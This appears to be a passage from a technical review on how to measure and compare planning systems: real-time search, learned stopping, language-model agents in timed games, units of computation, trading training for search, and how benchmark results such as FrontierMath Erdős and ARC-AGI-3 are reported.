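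For a fixed time cost, they prove that the best program runs the single procedure whose quality minus time cost is highest. If we treat each stopping time as a separate procedure, then for our two planners the bounded-optimal program is "run B for 4.39 seconds" when the time cost is 0.05 and "run A for 0.90 seconds" when it is 0.2.

The definition is less useful for grading a system. Nobody knows the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer, so a tester can't say how close a given program comes to it. The tester can still measure V for several programs on the same machine and compare them, which is in effect what a live test does.

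### Planning while the clock runs

In Richard Korf's real-time search, published in 1990, the planner gets a fixed amount of computation for each move. It looks a few moves ahead, takes the first step towards the state that its heuristic rates as most promising, and starts again from the new state. It also stores a more accurate estimate for the state it has just left, so it doesn't go round in circles forever. If the delivery truck enters a dead-end road, the planner rates that road as less and less promising until the truck turns back.

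This method will reach the goal if there are finitely many states, every move has a cost and the goal remains reachable from every state. Sokoban does not meet the last condition. A planner that has to push before it has looked far enough ahead can make the level unsolvable with its first move, so a fixed allowance per move is riskier there than in road navigation.

Other planners compute a whole plan before acting but account for the time that planning takes. A planner that ignores this time might spend five minutes on a route that depends on a train leaving in four minutes. In 2018, Cashmore and colleagues presented a planner that assumes execution starts when planning ends. As time passes, it stops working on partial plans that can no longer meet their deadlines.

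Researchers have since studied how to divide computing time among partial plans that expire at different times, to maximize the chance of finishing at least one. The planner shouldn't always work on the most promising plan first. Suppose plan 1 needs 40 more seconds of work, has an 80% chance of success and expires after 70 seconds. Plan 2 needs 30 more seconds, has a 60% chance of success and expires after 30 seconds. If the planner starts with plan 1, plan 2 expires in the meantime, and the overall chance of success is 80%. If it starts with plan 2, it has time for both, and the chance rises to 92% if the two are independent.

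### Learning when to stop

People who build game programs usually set the amount of search by hand. *Dynamic Thinker*, a 2025 workshop paper by Wang, describes a program that learns how much to search. It is based on Thinker, in which a neural network decides which moves to explore in a search tree but always takes the same number of search steps before a real move. Wang added an action that ends the search and a small reward penalty for each search step.

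The test was a packing problem with nine items and a bag that held 20 pounds. The best possible packing earned 1 point, and two versions of the task added a bonus of 1 or 2 points for finding it. For each penalty, Wang compared the new program with the fixed amount of search that did best.

| Task | Penalty per step | Learned stopping: score | Best fixed search: score | Learned stopping: steps per move | Best fixed search: steps per move |
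|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.002 | 0.933 | 0.900 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 1.839 | 6.9 | 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 1.600 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 2.767 | 19.8 | 19 |

Learned stopping did best in 18 of the 23 settings. It also distributed the search sensibly across moves. In one setting without a bonus, the program didn't search before the first move and searched more later. With a bonus of 2, where one wrong item can make the best packing impossible, it often used the maximum of 20 steps before the first move.

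The five losses occurred at very low or very high penalties. They probably came from difficulties in training, since a program that can choose how much to search could have copied one that always searches a fixed amount. A planning problem with nine items is also very small, so these results show that a program can learn to stop well, but not that the method works on competition tasks.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake. The game advanced each time the model had generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action. They also showed the model each new state while it was still reasoning, and gradually shortened the interval between game steps during training, starting from 1,600 tokens.

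A model trained on a version of Snake that waits for the player earned an average reward of 0.02 when the game updated every 50 tokens. Training on the moving game raised this to 0.55, and all three changes together raised it to 0.85. On a Snake task that the models had not seen in training, the reward rose from 0.01 to 0.60. The first model had trained on the same game for as many steps, so its near-zero score reflects poor timing more than a lack of skill at Snake. These scores alone don't show whether the trained model adjusts its reasoning to each situation or has only learned to reason briefly.

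### Language models in moving worlds

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also measured time in tokens. It compared an agent that reasons at length with one that must answer before each update. As the interval between updates shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the long-reasoning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it kept following plans for situations that had passed. The quick agent coped with the time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more complex.

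They then ran two models side by side. One reasoned without interruption, while the other read the first model's unfinished reasoning and the latest state of the game and chose each action in time. This combination scored 0.58 under the highest time pressure and 0.50 in the most complex games.

Newer models still have the same trouble. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games that can run at normal speed, in slow motion or with a pause for each response. In one, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The table shows the share of games that GPT-6 Astra solved at two levels of reasoning effort.

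| Speed of the game | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused for each response | 58% | 75% |

Extra reasoning raised the score by 17 percentage points when the game paused for it, but by only one point at normal speed. Someone relying on the paused test would therefore choose the higher effort, although at normal speed it cost $4.50 per attempt instead of $2.76 for almost the same result. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 at normal speed. One person and 20 games give only a rough idea of human performance, but 45% is far above the AI score of 9%.

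When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. Astra's reasoning was slow, but the scripts it wrote found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

Pan and colleagues did something similar with two models. Between games, the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. The score doesn't count GPT-6.1-sol's work between games, just as the competition's learning track doesn't count training time.

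A quick response isn't enough for a good score. All ten fast decision models that Pan and colleagues tested answered in under a second, but their average scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62, and one of the slowest scored highest.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) used 50 tasks, such as winning an online auction or steering a snake, to compare different clocks for how time passes while a model reasons. When the world paused during reasoning, more reasoning effort helped all six models compared. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 62% to 70%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 42% to 58%. When the world advanced one second for every 64 tokens, more effort lowered Claude's rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. When the world advanced in real time, more effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 16% to 8%. The best amount of reasoning therefore depends on both the model and the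 clock.

Tang and colleagues also tested 27 people, who succeeded in 72.0% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. People acted about every 0.9 seconds, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. On the web tasks, which come with detailed and often unfamiliar rules, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. A live score thus also depends on how quickly someone can read the instructions.

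### What planning costs people

The study of online chess games showed that people also ration their thinking. But to predict how much someone will plan, a researcher also needs to know how taxing that person finds planning.

*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) estimates these costs from behaviour. Participants choose a route and can click on locations to reveal their rewards, so the clicks show which consequences they considered. Felso's model assumes that people plan as well as possible given their personal costs, which include a cost for looking further into the future. The method then infers the costs that best explain a person's clicks. Someone who checks only the next step, although later steps matter more, will appear to have a high cost for looking ahead.

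Felso tested the method by changing the costs of planning in an experiment and checking whether the estimates changed accordingly. The method reliably recovered individual differences in the cost of depth for about 70% of participants. But the estimated costs did not predict what people reported about their planning habits, life satisfaction or psychiatric symptoms. This could mean that the questionnaires are inaccurate, which was one reason for developing the method, or that behaviour in a short game is a poor measure of planning in everyday life.

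The method also can't easily separate mental effort from skill. A person who looks only one step ahead may find further steps tiring or may be unable to keep track of them. A model that assumes everyone plans as well as possible has to attribute both cases to high mental effort.

### Does good stopping belong to planning ability?

Live scores for machines have the same problem, because they combine the quality of a system's plans with its judgement about when to stop planning. One might object that a tester interested in planning should pause the world and measure only the plans, because otherwise an excellent planner that thinks too long will look incompetent.

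Tang and colleagues take the opposite view. They divide real-time ability into three parts, one of which is adjusting the amount of reasoning to the available time. In a board game with ten seconds per move, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed. A language model that classified the failures attributed 19.0% of them to this kind of mistake.

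Deciding how long to think can reasonably be counted as part of planning. When the world changes during computation, thinking for another ten seconds has consequences, as any other action does. If planning means choosing actions by their consequences, then it includes predicting the result of thinking longer and comparing it with the result of acting now. This argument doesn't apply where the delay has no consequences, as when a company plans tomorrow's routes overnight.

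A model can also get a low live score because it responds too slowly, even if it plans well and judges well when to stop thinking. If it takes several seconds to produce even a short answer, it can't hit a key that moves every second. Lowering Astra's reasoning effort hardly changed its results at normal speed, so thinking less was not enough to fix its failures.

A performance profile can separate the effects of planning and stopping. Suppose planner B always runs for ten seconds, and each second lowers its score by 0.05. Its plans have a quality of 0.89, but its net score is only 0.39, below A's 0.50. With the best stopping time, B would have scored 0.58, so it loses 0.19 through poor stopping alone. No stopping time would get A to 0.58 at this penalty, because its plans aren't good enough. A system that recognises which tasks benefit from more planning time can beat the best fixed stopping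 time, as Wang's program did in most of its tests.

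## Which computation should be counted, and in what unit?

No unit of computation suits every kind of planner, and the choice of unit can determine which of two systems looks more efficient. The comparison also depends on whether computation done before the test is counted. One chess network that used no search reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, but it had learned from move ratings that took a chess engine the equivalent of 24 years to calculate. A test that counts only the computation during a game omits the computation used to produce those ratings.

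### Seven units

| Unit | What it makes comparable | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed seconds | How long someone waits for a plan | Faster or additional processors, busy servers, slow connections |
| Processor time | Programs that run on the same kind of processor | Different processors, work done on other machines |
| States examined | Search methods on the same task, whatever the computer | Some programs do far more work per state than others |
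| Tokens | Runs of the same language model | Larger networks, longer texts, different ways of dividing text into tokens |
| Arithmetic operations | Neural networks of different sizes | Search programs spend much of their time on memory and comparisons instead |
| Energy | Machines of any kind, and even people | Newer chips, and whether the figure includes cooling and idle time |
| Money | Anything a user can buy | Price changes, discounts, the seller's profit or loss |

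Elapsed time and processor time differ whenever several processors work at once. If three planners run in parallel on three cores for 30 minutes, they use 90 minutes of processor time. Local processor time also excludes work done on other machines, so a program that queries a language model on a remote server adds almost none while it waits for the answer.

Counting the states a search examines makes the result independent of the computer's speed, but it treats every state as requiring the same amount of computation. In the twelve-city delivery task, A* examined 4 states, while a search without a heuristic examined at least 14. But A* also had to solve a simplified task for every state it scored.

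Researchers can sometimes convert one unit into another. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) converts states into arithmetic operations for a program that plays the board game Hex and runs the same small network for each state it examines. Each state takes about 4.12 million operations, so a search through 512 states takes about 2.1 billion. There is no such conversion rate between Fast Downward's states and a language model's tokens.

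Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, ask researchers to state the unit of every budget and to report separately any resources they can't convert to that unit. Suppose a system writes several answers and picks one by comparing every pair. If it writes 100 answers instead of 10, a budget that counts only answers grows tenfold, while the number of comparisons grows 110-fold, from 45 to 4,950.

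### Three minutes, without the language model

*Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines the planner Fast Downward with the language model DeepSeek-R1. The program first splits a task into subtasks in a suitable order. If Fast Downward runs out of time on a subtask, the language model suggests an intermediate state to aim for, and the planner tries again. The program allows up to about ten suggestions per subtask.

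The planner had a three-minute limit, which excluded time spent on language-model calls. Yu and colleagues explain that this time depends on things like internet speed and the device. The table shows how many tasks each method solved.

| Method | Blocks world (50 tasks) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery, with random names (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| Splitting the task, no language model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 |
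| Splitting the task, with suggested states | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 35 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 50 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

Excluding the calls is understandable, since a slow connection doesn't reflect the quality of a planning method, but it treats them as instantaneous. If each suggestion took a minute, ten of them would add ten minutes to a three-minute limit. A fairer comparison would have given Fast Downward the same extra time.

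The exclusion affects only some of the results. Splitting the task needed no language model and accounts for the whole improvement in Logistics. The suggestions added only nine tasks in the blocks world and four in Depot, so the uncounted time matters for those 13. Yu and colleagues also report the planner's running time and the number of calls separately, so readers can see part of the computation.

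GPT-5's lead over Fast Downward in the blocks world, 50 tasks to 26, is harder to interpret. GPT-5 had no comparable time limit. Yu and colleagues also ran the planner in its optimal configuration, so it had to rule out shorter plans, while GPT-5 needed only a valid plan.

### A person's time, not the machine's

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the testing organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, a widely quoted measure in hours. It is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, not the time the model spends computing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which people can easily misread as how long it could work.

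METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert takes for each task, then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model has a two-hour horizon if it completes 90% of the tasks that take an expert ten minutes, half of those that take two hours, and 10% of those that take a day. The time the model itself takes does not affect its horizon.

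The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, with human working time as the scale. If a faster computer halved the model's running time but the model completed the same tasks, the horizon would stay the same. The horizon also depends strongly on the kind of task. A note by METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models' visual perception is poor. It gives an uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the models that were newest at the time.

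### Can a system do all its planning in advance?

Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that lookup tables like the one for the delivery task become impractically large as tasks grow, even if preparing them takes no computation.

Imagine a robot with n sensors that each report yes or no, and a single decision to make, which is whether to act. There are 2ⁿ situations and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible tables. With two sensors, this gives 4 situations and 16 tables. The designer might hope to replace a large table with a compact circuit made of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no signals into one. But there are at most

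16^g · (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with g gates, because there are 16 kinds of gate and each of the 2g + 1 connections can start at any gate or sensor. If there are fewer circuits than tables, some tables have no circuit of that size. Setting the two numbers equal gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30. For most tables, then, the circuit also grows exponentially.

This argument holds for a typical table, but the tables that people want may be unusually regular. In one of Ginsberg's examples, the task is to stack nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". This involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations, but the simple method for the blocks world covers all of them in a few lines of code.

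Nils Nilsson had produced a complete set of responses for the fruitcake task by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to clear a given one. Ginsberg replied that this success was hardly surprising, given what the sensors provided. A test that timed only the final lookup would have left out the computation done by the sensors.

Ginsberg thought an agent could sensibly plan ahead for all reasonably likely situations, as long as it could think again when something else happened.

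### Chess without search

Chess has too many positions to list in a table, but a network can learn to approximate one. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish rate every legal move in every position. Rating 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each took about 8,864 days of computation. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict the ratings. To play, it predicts a rating for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest one, without searching through the moves that could follow.

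The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz games on the website Lichess. It couldn't have memorised its answers, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, which has a separate rating scale:

| Program | Search during the game | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 |
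| The 270-million-parameter network | None | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | None | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 |
| Stockfish | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations per move | 2858 |
| Stockfish | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

The network finished 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data, so it should score about 8.5% of the available points in a match between them. Search added 440 Elo points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. Training had therefore replaced much of the search, but not all of it.

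The two versions of Stockfish had about the same total time per position but used it differently. One spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which comes to 1.5 seconds for a position with about 30 legal moves. The other could divide the 1.5 seconds freely among the moves and was 224 points stronger.

If a test counts only computation during the game, the network uses no search. If the test also counts the engine time spent on preparation and divides it by the number of moves the network plays, the result is almost nine days per move for a thousand moves, but less than a second per move for a billion. At about 510 million moves, it equals the time used by a Stockfish that thinks for 1.5 seconds per move. These figures exclude the computation that trained and ran the network.

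### Trading training for search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how far training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing against itself, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. On the 9-by-9 board, he let saved versions search from 1 to 512 states per move.

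A program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single state. For example, if a program needs to search 450 states per move, one with ten times the training would need 30, and one with a hundred times the training would need 2. If a test counted only search, the last program would appear 225 times as efficient as the first, although all three play equally well.

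Whether the extra training reduces total computation depends on how much the program is used. Suppose the first program took 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to train and the second took 10¹⁶. The second examines 420 fewer states per move, which saves about 1.7 billion operations at 4.12 million per state. It would have to play about 5.2 million moves to offset the additional training.

Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily. His explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Search therefore needs little computation for a single decision, but training needs less in total when there are many decisions.

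The ratio of 10 to 15 comes from one game and one board size, so it may not hold for PDDL tasks. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar relation between training and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago. Those results support the finding that strength grows predictably with training, but not the rate at which training replaces search.

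### Should training count?

The best reason to count training is that a developer can otherwise improve a score by doing the same work during training instead of during the test. In the planning competition's learning track, for example, the score doesn't count a day of training per domain. Someone who wants to know how efficiently a method acquires planning ability needs to know that training time.

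It is often unclear how much training computation to count toward a given task. A language model's training also covers subjects such as French and chemistry, and nobody knows what share of it contributed to stacking blocks. The same problem arises with classical planners, which contain decades of programmers' work, and with people, who have been to school before they take a planning test. If training is divided among all the tasks a model performs, each task's share falls with every new task, so the same model would seem to need less computation per task the more people used it.

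Someone choosing among existing planners can reasonably leave out the computation used in training, because it has already been done and the computation needed for the next task matters more. However, the result is then weak evidence for claims about the training method. A planner that was trained on very similar tasks may also need more computation on unfamiliar ones.

### Five ways to report one result

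*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a mathematics test that shows how much the form of a report matters. The test consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. As in a planning benchmark, a program checks the answers and the cost of each attempt is known, although the task is mathematics rather than planning in the PDDL sense.

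Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It settled conjecture 74 for $218 and conjecture 126 for $247. The table reports this outcome in five ways. The score that falls with cost uses the planning competition's agile formula, with dollars in place of seconds. The curve also uses later attempts at the same two conjectures.

| Form of report | Astra's result |
|---|---|
| One fixed budget | 2 of 68 |
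| Score that falls with cost | 0.09 of 68 |
| Curve of successes against budget | About 0.3 at $100, 1.2 at $200 and 2 at $300 |
| Successes per unit of computation | About one per $10,000 |
| Cost per task | About $300 on average |

**One fixed budget** is easy to understand, but the score depends on the limit. Astra disproved a third conjecture, number 1, in the same run, but only after spending $405, which was over the $300 limit. The run got that far because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed the third success. If the lower prices had been correct, Astra would have scored 3 of 68 instead of 2 with the same computation.

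A score that falls with cost is nearly useless here. The two solutions score only 0.06 and 0.03 points because they came close to the limit, but a mathematician would hardly care whether a proof cost $218 or $20. The formula makes more sense for tasks that people need to solve quickly and often.

**The curve** contains the most information. Astra solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271, and conjecture 126 in all four, for between $154 and $249. With a $100 limit, two of the six attempts at conjecture 74 would have succeeded and none of the four at conjecture 126, which gives an expected 0.33 solutions from one attempt at each. These figures are rough, because some attempts used different settings and the model was shown how much money it had left. A reliable curve would need many more runs, each of which can cost hundreds of dollars.

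The number of **successes per unit of computation** is useful for comparing costs, but it also depends on the budget. If every unsuccessful attempt used its full allowance, a solution would cost about $20,000 with a $100 limit and $10,000 with a $300 limit. The larger budget is more efficient because most attempts at the two solvable conjectures need more than $100. The ratio can also be high for a system that solves only one easy task cheaply.

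**Cost per task** estimates what a user will pay. It should be reported with a success rate, since a system that gives up immediately has the lowest cost. Reporting only the cheapest success would be even more misleading, because it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. Astra once solved conjecture 74 for $47, but nobody knew in advance which of the 68 conjectures it could solve.

### Two solutions or five?

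The testers gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

Both numbers are correct, but only the two solutions found within the fixed budget should be compared with the results of the other four models, which had no extra attempts. The five solutions are better evidence of what Astra can do with a larger budget. For two of the five, Astra succeeded in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed.

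Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reports on its results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions come from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Such announcements are harder to interpret than the test because, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a figure of $2,000 for Astra's earlier results leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of developing the model.

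### Counting actions instead of computation

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal before planning how to reach it. The test measures efficiency by counting actions, which are moves that affect the game. It does not count reasoning steps, calls to other programs or retries inside the model.

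If a system takes a actions to complete a level and a typical successful person takes h, the official score for the level, as *VISTA* (2026) writes it out, is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A system that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels have more weight, and in a five-level game the last one makes up a third of the score.

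The designers say that counting actions penalises brute force, but this holds only when a system tries out moves in the game itself. Once a system has worked out the rules, it can search through millions of states in its own world model, play only the shortest solution and receive full credit. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra was able to run code and wrote search programs for some of the games. Counting actions suits situations where actions are dangerous or expensive and computation is cheap, but it can't show whether a system planned efficiently.

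ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results from September 2026, each from a different harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
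|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter. Maximum effort also cost less than no reasoning in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns.

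A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On the same harness, Astra still led by 55 points, rather than 92.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, but it cost far more than the human players. It averaged about $315 per game over the set's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost about 18 times as much as a person who completed the game. ARC Prize also calculated what the energy used by a player's brain would cost as electricity, which is 0.067 cents per game, and considers this a closer comparison with AI. By that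 figure, Astra was almost half a million times as expensive as a person. But the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings and staff, so brain energy should be compared with the model's electricity alone.
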